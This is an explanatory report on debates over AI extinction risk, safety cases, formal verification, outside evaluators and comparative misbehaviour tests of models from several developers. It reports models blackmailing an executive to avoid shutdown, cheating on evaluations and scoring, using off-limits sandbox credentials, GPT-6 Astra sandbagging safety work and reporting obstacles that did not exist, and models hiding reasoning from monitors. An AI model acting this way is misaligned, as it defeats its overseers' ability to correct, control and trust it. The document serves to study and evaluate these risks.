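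Pope is right that the two processes work at different levels, which weakens the comparison a good deal. The remedy is harder to apply than it looks, though, because developers have to notice what they are rewarding. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, grants in *A Non-Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that current models sometimes scheme, cheat and lie. He says developers can often trace this to a particular reward, such as one for pleasing users or passing coding tests. But people found these causes partly because they could recognise the bad behaviour, which gets harder once AI does work that people can't check.

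Barak also thinks the line between growing a system and designing one is blurry. Microsoft Windows has tens of millions of lines of code that nobody fully understands, and engineers still discover serious flaws in it, yet they can shape it and people can use it. This is a fair reply to the claim that control requires complete understanding. However, Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about failures that, unlike flaws in Windows, depend on whether anyone is testing for them.

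### One chance or many?

Barak's biggest disagreement with the book is about whether there will be only one chance to get alignment right. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is. Barak replies that AI has improved continuously so far, with different skills passing the human level at different times. He argues that if alignment were failing, people would see accidents of growing size well before one that killed everybody. He therefore expects humanity to get many chances at AI safety, though he thinks it is perfectly capable of wasting them all.

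Readers debated this with Barak in the comments, and one quoted a passage from the book's website. The passage describes testing whether a co-worker called Bob would make a good dictator by first making him the mock dictator of a town. Bob may behave well only because the townspeople can still fight back. Barak answered that AI developers will test many Bobs. Some will do an intern's work, later ones will manage teams, and eventually one might run a town and then a province. For the danger to stay hidden, every Bob would have to conceal its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes in everything else.

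That makes a long, flawless deception by early models seem unlikely. Even with gradual progress, there will still be a first time that an AI is able to take over, but the last step to that point can be smaller. One reader remarked that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a new setting need not differ in any way that matters. Garriga-Alonso expects no new model to gain a decisive advantage, because new models cost so much to train and have improved so smoothly.

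Pope has also questioned the main historical example of a sudden jump, the rise of humans. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he argues that our ancestors progressed so quickly because they became able to pass on what they learned, whereas most of what earlier animals learned had died with them. AI developers already carry what one system learned into the next, so Pope does not think AI can make a sudden jump by the same means.

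Gradual progress can still be too fast to learn from. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, told Barak that he also expected fairly continuous progress, but so fast that an AI would take over for good before any had taken over its developer's data centre and been caught. Another reader worried that companies would train away whatever misbehaviour they saw. The observed rate would then fall to zero, which would look like progress even if the training had only taught the models to avoid detection.

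Passing a safety test might be much weaker evidence about a model than failing one. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or to be hiding bad goals, and that it would pass the test 99% of the time if safe and 90% of the time if hiding bad goals. A pass would raise the chance that the model is safe from 50% to only 52%, while a failure would cut it to 9%.

Critics object that this makes the pessimists' theory impossible to refute. Barak calls the book's outlook anti-empirical, and *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes the objection in its title. One reader who shared the book's worries offered Barak a test, saying it would be encouraging if today's models almost never lied in their reasoning, deleted whole codebases or refused reasonable requests, since developers say they can keep such problems under control. But the reader added that passing the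 test probably wouldn't change their overall view, which rather supports Barak's point.

Barak thinks recursive self-improvement is the only plausible route to a real jump. If one model takes eight months to train a better successor, the next takes four, and the time keeps halving, the whole endless series finishes within sixteen months. In 2025, he did not think AI was heading that way.

### What people inside the developers said in September 2026

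A year later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that internal results led him to strongly expect that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He agreed with MIRI that developers grow AI more than they design it. He also wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to responsibly keep scaling up its AI at full speed for much longer.

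Pachocki distinguishes two kinds of alignment. Goal alignment means an AI tries to accomplish the goal it is given, which includes working out what people mean by their instructions. Value alignment means it holds to general principles and acts reasonably when its instructions are unclear or conflict, or when it meets a strange or hostile situation. Suppose a company tells an AI to cut costs, and the AI finds it could do so by faking safety inspections. An AI with good values would refuse even if nobody had forbidden it. Pachocki admits the boundary is blurry, since really caring about someone's goal requires some grasp of the values behind it, but he thinks value alignment is what matters in the long run.

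An obedient AI is dangerous in the wrong hands because it would carry out bad orders. An AI with good values might refuse such orders, even from its own developer, but the developer still chooses which values to train.

For Pachocki, the hard part of alignment is generalisation, or how a model extends what it learned in training to new situations. Smarter models work with more abstract concepts and in less familiar settings, increasingly among other AIs. Developers can't train a model on every situation, and no satisfactory theory predicts what it will do in a new one. Pachocki doubts they will get such a theory soon without help from more powerful AI. The model's values also have to hold when it believes nobody is supervising it.

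Developers mainly use two methods to give models good values, and Pachocki thinks both have weaknesses. One is to reward a model for following a written set of principles. This works well in the average case but depends on how many situations the training covers. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems in 2026, they followed a rule against manipulating people but did other things that went against the spirit of their training.

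The other method tries to bring out the decent characters a model has already absorbed from human writing. But if developers then train the model hard enough on very difficult objectives, it can learn to distort its decent-seeming thoughts to achieve them. This is a direct problem for Garriga-Alonso's view, because human writing may give a model a good start that later training undoes.

Pachocki doesn't expect to predict how models will generalise, so he relies heavily on monitoring them. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and OpenAI has tried not to reward or punish that reasoning, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki reports that monitoring this reasoning is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI does have to supervise. They have also become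 better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing their reasoning down.

Pachocki's essay warns about speed, but it does not claim that the problem is unsolvable. He calls GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and hopes that researchers can make models' reasoning easier to monitor again.

The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. TheWrap (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic, publicly agreed that staff believe AI could kill everyone. Hubinger put the chance of this at more than 10% within the next decade. He considered the risk from present models low, but wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to have one.

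Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising very capable AI, said developers carry on anyway because they have commercial incentives and believe they are racing against less responsible rivals. The second reason makes sense only if a more responsible developer is more likely to find a plan, or would stop if it couldn't find one.

Companies that warn about their own products deserve some suspicion. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, the New York legislator Alex Bores points out that technology companies often call for rules in public and lobby against them in private, and cites OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits. But saying that your employer has no plan for controlling AI is worse advertising than saying that AI is powerful. Hubinger's statement seems honest, though it covers only what Anthropic knew at the time.

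### How much difference effort could make

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety research group Redwood Research, thinks the chance of disaster varies enormously with how hard people try to prevent it. He describes four plans, in descending order of effort. Plan A involves ten years of international cooperation. By Plan C, a leading company has only a few months to devote to safety, and in Plan D the work falls to a small team inside a mostly indifferent company.

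Greenblatt estimates the chance of an AI takeover at about 7% under Plan A and 75% if hardly anyone tries to prevent one. He writes, in a passage that Transformer quotes, that risk is "very elastic to how much people try".

| Whose estimate | Chance | Of what | Assuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research leaders | Above 90% | Human extinction | No aggressive policy response soon |
| Greenblatt | 75% | AI takeover | Hardly anyone makes an effort |
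| Hubinger | Above 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade | Nothing stated |
| Greenblatt | 7% | AI takeover | About ten years for safety work |
| Dalrymple | 5–8% | Human extinction | No further progress on alignment |

These are personal judgements about somewhat different events, so the differences between people's estimates are less informative than the difference between Greenblatt's two figures. Dalrymple's estimate is the hardest to reconcile with the others because it is about as low as Greenblatt's best case, even though it assumes no further progress on alignment.

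MIRI doesn't quite make the claim that Greenblatt's estimates contradict, that no amount of effort would help. It wants to delay superintelligence for a long time, and thinks that learning to align it could easily take several generations of researchers. Both think that enough time and work would help, but they disagree about how much is enough. A reader commenting on *The Problem* at LessWrong thought that even three years to work with roughly human-level AI would make a takeover look a third as likely. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that loss of control is more likely than not under current race conditions. To change those conditions, he proposes a deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until about 2040.

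A careful company might move the world from Plan D to Plan C, but no company acting alone can bring about Greenblatt's most favourable case either, because that case requires ten years of international cooperation.

### "Not yet" and "never"

Yudkowsky and Soares leave open the possibility that someone could eventually build a safe superintelligence. MIRI expects that there are ways to do it in principle and calls them a long-term hope. None of the four premises depends on the formal limits on what anyone can prove about a computer program. Pachocki, Hubinger and MIRI agree that nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe, but they disagree about whether developers can find out while they keep building more capable AI.

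OpenAI plans to build an automated AI researcher and use it to work on alignment. Pachocki argues that progress on alignment has usually come with progress in AI generally. His example is the monitoring of written reasoning, which became possible only with models that reason in writing. MIRI thinks it unsound to have unaligned AI do alignment research, because people would have to trust systems they don't yet know how to align. Barak thinks this overlooks AIs of intermediate capability, which may be able to help a good deal without being too dangerous to use. His argument is reasonable for the next few years, when people can still check much of the work, but it is less clear how anyone would know when to stop trusting the AI's answers.

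If "not yet" is right, a developer's judgement matters because someone has to decide when the problem is solved. Suppose five developers could each build superintelligence, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that its method is safe. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 41%. Reducing each developer's chance of error to 1% would lower that chance to about 5%.

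## Proofs and safety cases: evidence that outsiders can check

A developer's judgement matters less if other people can check it. Suppose a careful developer has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that its AI is safe, and a careless one has a 50% chance. If outsiders catch 99% of these mistakes before anyone uses the AI, the chances of an unsafe release fall to 0.1% and 0.5%, and it hardly matters who the developer is. If they catch only half, the chances are 5% and 25%, and who the developer is still matters a great deal.

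A mathematical proof would be the best evidence, because anyone can check its steps without having to trust its author. A safety case, which is an organised argument with evidence attached, is weaker, but a reviewer can at least dispute it. AI companies have begun to write safety cases for their frontier models, but none has a proof that a frontier model is safe.

### Why there is no general test

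Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) proved in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that no program can tell from an AI's code, for every possible AI, whether it will harm people.

Their proof builds on the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. Alan Turing showed that no program can solve this in every case. If such a tester existed, somebody could write a second program that runs the tester on the second program's own code and then does the opposite of what the tester predicts, looping forever if the prediction is that it will stop and stopping if the prediction is that it will loop. Either way, the tester would be wrong.

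A perfect test for whether programs cause harm is impossible, because it would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. For any program, someone could write a new one that runs the original in isolation and does something harmful if the original finishes. The new program causes harm exactly when the original stops, so testing the new one for harm would show whether the original stops. Rice's theorem extends this to any property of programs' behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that people may not even be able to tell whether a machine is superintelligent.

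This rules out a test that gives the right answer for every program, but not a proof about one particular program. The same paper gives the example of a busy beaver, a tiny program that writes more marks before it stops than any other program of its size. No general method can identify busy beavers, and in 2016 mathematicians did not know which five-state program was the busy beaver, partly because they could not tell whether about 40 candidates would ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

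The paper also defines containment strictly, requiring a control to stop an AI whenever it would do harm and let it run whenever it wouldn't. A developer could drop the second requirement and run only programs it can prove safe. It would reject many harmless programs, but it wouldn't have to solve the halting problem.

Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that this would help with superintelligence. Formal verification, or proving that software meets a stated requirement, works only for restricted programs and inputs, in uses such as train scheduling. A superintelligence working on epidemics or climate change would take the state of the whole world as its input. This is a strong objection to the idea that we could prove in advance that such an AI will behave well in everything it does. The objection is weaker if the AI only hands over a piece of work, such as a program or a design, because people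 may be able to prove things about the work without understanding the AI.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a way to get such proofs. Their 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The proposal has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings;
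- a safety specification, which states mathematically what effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

They argue that tests alone cannot give this kind of assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its precautions within a day of its release. Bridges were also unreliable until engineers understood the theory better. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the failure rate later fell below 0.4% per decade.

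One of their examples is a language model that translates software from C, a programming language in which small mistakes often create security holes, into Rust, which prevents many of them. The specification requires the new program to do the same thing as the old one and to be free of certain kinds of security hole. The world model describes which inputs the program can receive and what an attacker can do. The verifier then looks for a proof that the new program meets the specification for every permitted input. If the language model has changed what one line does, by mistake or on purpose, there is no such proof and nobody should use the translation.

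The proof's validity doesn't depend on who trained the language model or whether the model is aligned. Checking a finished proof takes only a few hundred lines of code, so a customer or regulator could do it. But the proof covers only what the world model includes. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

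The developer can still matter in two ways. Whoever writes the specification decides what counts as safe, so a developer that writes its own could prove that its AI follows a harmful rule. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have society set the limits on risk through collective deliberation. The developer also has to run the system that the proof describes, and a dishonest developer could run a different one unless outsiders can inspect its computers.

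### Can anyone model the world, or define harm?

Translating a program involves a small, well-defined world, but a self-driving car has to deal with weather, other drivers and pedestrians. Dalrymple and colleagues would give the car monitors that check the world model's assumptions during the drive, and a backup system that takes over when the assumptions fail. The backup would follow a smaller set of essential safety rules.

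Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a safety guarantee can allow for errors in its model of the world. They are responding to the possible objection that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Suppose the model has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each step. A plan that is provably safe in the model is then at least 99.9% likely to be safe in reality over 1,000 steps, but the guaranteed probability falls to 37% over a million steps.

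They also argue that an AI could threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if it could, accurate models of the world must be possible. This shows at most that the AI could have such a model, possibly one that no person could read. Their remaining reply is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, and a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't make a strong guarantee easier to obtain.

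People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that an accurate model of human behaviour would itself amount to AGI. They suggest listing what a person might do and requiring the AI to be safe in every case. This avoids predicting people, but it can demand too much. For example, a car that had to be safe whatever any pedestrian did could hardly drive down a busy street.

Specifying harm is as difficult as modeling the world. Suppose a developer requires that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the person who receives it. The developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but nobody can reliably read a model's beliefs. A simpler measure, such as the number of complaints, might work until the AI tried to lower that number, perhaps by discouraging people from complaining.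 This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using cautious specifications that forbid some harmless actions along with harmful ones, and having AI propose specifications and find faults in them. They add that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the AI should do. This claim is less convincing now that developers train models on principles written in ordinary language, although such training gives no guarantee.

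Their narrower proposals look more promising. These include DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in certain places or for a limited time. Such a synthesiser would give some protection against misuse of any developer's AI, including models that anyone can download.

The biggest advance since 2024 has been in writing proofs. Proving even simple properties of software at that time took experts a lot of work, and Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI would do most of it. AI systems can now write long mathematical proofs that computers check. But checking a proof does not show whether the world model is accurate or whether the specification captures what people mean by harm, so those problems remain. Dalrymple has since become more optimistic about AI without such guarantees.

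### Safety cases

Other industries have long had to judge systems that nobody could prove safe, and have often used safety cases to do so, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). The main claim in a safety case rests on smaller claims, and each of those rests on evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends safety cases as a way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The developer then has to argue that the system is safe, rather than simply point out that nobody has shown it to be dangerous.

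In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" but admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

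OpenAI's guidelines have several senior managers review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the training run, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. The managers in charge of a run also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes technical measures such as tamper-proof records of what AI agents do and alerts that can pause a run automatically. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, not the later use of the model.

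By November, OpenAI required a model to pass one safety review before staff could use it outside research and another before its public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that each review considers whether the combined protections are enough for the model's abilities and access. An internal advisory group may review the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it. OpenAI has held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that did not meet its standards. But all of these reviewers belong to OpenAI or to the foundation that oversees it.

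OpenAI relies on several layers of protection, including sandboxes (sealed computing environments), monitoring and the model's own alignment. How much each layer adds depends on whether it fails independently of the others. Two safeguards that each miss 10% of escape attempts will together miss only 1% if their failures are independent, but 10% if the same attempts get past both. A safety case that relies on several layers therefore needs evidence that they don't share a weakness, which is hard to get when a capable model may be looking for one.

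### Letting outsiders in

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with the outside evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, partly to complement its safety cases. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the four claims Apollo will test, which illustrate how the parts of a safety case depend on one another.

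| Claim that Apollo will test | What might support it | How it could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Training data and records | Nobody noticed a reward that encouraged it |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | Results of tests and simulated attacks | The model suspected a test and behaved well |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Logs and flagged behaviour | The monitors missed an attempt |
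| People could detect the reasoning behind subversion | Trials of the monitoring system | The model did not write its reasoning down |

The claim about internal use can be no stronger than the claim about detection. A year without an alert is good evidence that there were few attempts if monitors would catch 90% of them, but almost no evidence if they would catch only 5%. Pachocki has warned that monitoring models' written reasoning is becoming less reliable.

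OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its published reports, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. These are decent terms for a voluntary arrangement, but readers still have to trust Apollo about anything removed at OpenAI's request. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

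### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic has gone further in publishing its arguments. Its current safety framework requires a risk report every three to six months, covering the dangers Anthropic considers, the evidence about them and the company's precautions. The framework's promise about outside review is weaker. As Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic says only that it will "work towards a practice of" seeking such review.

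In 2025, the nonprofit METR had already reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage, meaning harm that a model might deliberately do while working for Anthropic or its customers. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy, a critical review by its own staff, and interviews with key employees. METR (2025) agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not reveal. METR thought this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited, but that reason weakens as models become more capable.

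In March, METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and found weak reasoning in several places. It was most concerned that Anthropic's alignment tests might not be sensitive enough, because models may behave better when they suspect they are being tested. In a separate review of Anthropic's argument about the risks of AI automating research, METR read five passages left out of the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report afterwards, so outside review can also improve an argument.

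In its next risk report, a 186-page document from August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog rud.is. It still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous material. The gap had undermined an earlier rating of its protection against known chemical and biological weapons.

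Admitting such a gap makes a developer's report more believable but makes the developer look worse. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with revealing a lot that it didn't have to, some of it alarming. A less candid company could have left this out and appeared safer. As long as disclosure is voluntary, outsiders need to know something about a developer's honesty to interpret its report, and a checkable safety case should make that unnecessary.

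According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR has since questioned the method of Anthropic's risk reporting while affirming that the risk is low. These positions are compatible, because a reviewer can accept a conclusion from its own experience with similar models and still think the argument offered for it would be inadequate for a more dangerous model.

In November, METR published a deeper investigation, based on about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with Anthropic's staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR also compared the public and private versions of the August report, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was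 occurring". This is some of the best evidence that outside review is worth having, because nobody could have discovered the understatement from the public report alone.

But the public cannot check METR's finding either, because Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish about it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second concern is a problem for safety cases in general, because evidence about what a model can do may also help a rival build one.

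METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though they give it free access to their models. That makes it more independent than a paid consultant, but a company can still refuse it access unless the law requires an audit. METR has also shown that reviewers can apply one method to several developers. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

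### Evidence from inside the model

Most of the evidence in these safety cases concerns what models do and whether people would catch them misbehaving. A stronger case would show why a model behaves well, and so whether it would keep doing so in untested situations. Interpretability research tries to find this out by studying the numbers inside the model. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes what success would allow, including switching off the parts of a model responsible for deception and continuously checking its inner workings during use.

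In 2023, researchers found that particular combinations of artificial neurons seemed to stand for particular concepts, which raised high hopes for interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how those hopes faded. Different teams mapped the same model and got different results. A combination that seemed to mean "God" could also respond to text with no logical connection to religion. Lie detectors built from the maps generally did no better than simpler methods.

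The outlook improved somewhat in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of Goodfire reported that most neurons in large language models have one central concept each, and that people can now understand most of them. Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this an important advance but not a sign that anyone will soon solve interpretability. Knowing what each neuron does is far from enough to predict what the whole model will do.

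Some researchers have stopped waiting for a complete explanation of how AI models work. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes one team's move to more practical work, which the team judges by results on measurable tasks related to safety problems in today's models.

That is sensible if powerful models are arriving soon, but safety cases will have to do without a full explanation for now. An outside reviewer could still test a lie detector, for example, by training a model to deceive people and counting how often the detector catches it. This would measure how well the detector catches deception that researchers have planted, but a model that learned to deceive on its own might do it differently.

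## The same tests and failures across different developers' models

Much of the evidence in a safety case comes from tests of how a model behaves, and researchers can run the same test on models from several developers. The same failures appear in almost every developer's models, but at very different rates, and two models from one company can differ greatly too. This doesn't fit the idea that unsafe behaviour comes mainly from careless developers, because careful developers' models should then largely avoid it. It also doesn't fit the idea that the technology is the cause, because every developer's models should then show the behaviour about equally often.

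### The blackmail experiment

The best-known comparison is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which tested whether models would act against a company they worked for. In its main scenario, a model handled email at a fictional company and had a goal to pursue. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Nobody told the model to blackmail anyone, but threatening to reveal the affair might stop the shutdown. In other scenarios, models could leak confidential documents or deny emergency medical care to a dying person who stood in their way.

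Anthropic tested 16 models, including its own and others from OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta each did so in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 79%. VentureBeat reports rates of 65% to 96% for leading models. Fortune (2025) quotes the researchers' conclusion that the behaviour was "not a quirk of any particular company's approach".

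The scenario was contrived. Anthropic deliberately left the model few choices, and real offices seldom present an assistant with both a threat to its existence and the means to prevent it. The 96% is therefore not an estimate of how often an office assistant would blackmail someone. But the contrived setup doesn't explain why nearly all the models resorted to blackmail, even though different companies had trained them separately, on different data and with different written principles.

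The study is much weaker evidence for ranking the models. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, advise treating such tests as proof that all the models will sometimes do these things, rather than as a measure of which model is worse. Anthropic's researchers had designed the scenarios around problems they already knew Claude had, which may have made Claude look worse. They also had to modify the scenario for o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models that reason in writing. In the modified version, o3 blackmailed the executive in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Those figures don't show how much of the drop came from the models and how much from the modification.

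### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also ran the tests on its own models for comparison and relaxed some of the outside filters that normally block dangerous requests.

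Most of Anthropic's results came from an AI agent that held thousands of simulated conversations with each model and tried to draw out bad behaviour. A second AI scored the conversations, almost always with no information identifying the model being tested. OpenAI used more conventional sets of test questions. One set checked whether a model followed its operator's instructions when a user tried to override them. Others covered jailbreaks (prompts written to get round safety training) and scheming (here, deceiving people in pursuit of a goal).

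| Test | Stronger models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to help with harm (Anthropic's) | o3, Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 |
| Not encouraging delusions (Anthropic's) | o3 and others | GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 |
| Keeping to the operator's instructions (OpenAI's) | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini |
| Resisting jailbreaks (OpenAI's) | o3, o4-mini | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
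| Not scheming (OpenAI's) | o3, Claude Sonnet 4 | o4-mini, Claude Opus 4 |

In the scheming tests, each company had one of the two best models and one of the weaker ones, so knowing which company made a model said little about how likely it was to scheme. The misuse tests showed a clearer difference. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave simulated users detailed help with planning terrorist attacks and making bombs, often after a simple request, while Claude Opus 4 usually needed a more elaborate pretext. But o3 was about as cautious as Claude Sonnet 4, so the difference didn't hold for all of the companies' models. And when Anthropic used a different auditing agent that chose its own lines of attack, o3 no longer did better than the Claude models.

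OpenAI (2025) warned against sweeping conclusions from its half of the exercise, with good reason. A company's tests tend to target faults it has found in its own models. For example, OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions used prompts that people had discovered by attacking OpenAI's models, so Claude's good results were not very surprising. Anthropic ran OpenAI's models on software it had built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with their tools in about 6% of conversations. The Claude models succeeded more often than OpenAI's in a test of covert sabotage, but Anthropic attributed most of the difference to Claude's greater skill with this software.

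Neither company found a model that was badly misaligned overall, but both found worrying behaviour in every model they tested. In another 2025 investigation, OpenAI and Apollo Research looked for models deliberately withholding or distorting information that mattered to a task. They found this in o3, o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

### Bigger gaps in newer tests

By 2026, independent testers were comparing developers' models as well. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tests each to see whether they would break the rules to finish a task. All five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). One model tried to reach AISI's own test systems when given a task that AISI had set up wrongly and nobody could solve. When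 researchers later asked the models about their cheating, the models both described what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time.

More capable models did not cheat more often. AISI concluded that the rate of cheating depended more on how a developer had trained and aligned a model than on how capable the model was. If so, every developer has to deal with cheating but can do a good deal to reduce it.

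The security company Gray Swan found much larger differences in December 2026. It measured how often models in 25 scenarios exploited a flaw in a task's scoring instead of doing the task. Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë*, an Albanian news report, reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. The rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. Open-weight models from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot were in the worst group, as were some from the American company Nvidia.

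This is the best evidence here that the developer matters. Two companies' models did far better than the rest, and a difference between 1% and 60% is too large to be explained by details of the test. But the ranking changed when Gray Swan tested whether attackers could take over a model by hiding instructions in the text it was reading. Google's Gemini 4 models did best, with attacks succeeding about 2% of the time, compared with 65% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94% for an Nvidia model. Developers seem to be good at preventing the failures they have worked on, but a company that has nearly eliminated one kind can still have a serious problem with another.

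### How much models from one developer differ

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it reported how often its models used off-limits credentials or files in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios and Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, although Anthropic had trained all three with the same stated commitment to safety.

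OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra developed a fault that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had not shown. In August 2026, OpenAI staff noticed that Astra was abandoning working solutions on safety projects and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. One project, on detecting sabotage by models, made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model.

To test whether the subject of the work was responsible, OpenAI wrote pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. As ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* explains, only the names, comments and documentation changed, so one version looked like safety research and the other like work on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap.

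Open refusals explained little of the difference. The gap was still 5 percentage points without them, and 4.7 points when OpenAI also excluded runs in which Astra's written reasoning contained a decision to hold back help. It fell to 0.75 points only after OpenAI removed every run in which the reasoning contained any ethical doubt, however brief.

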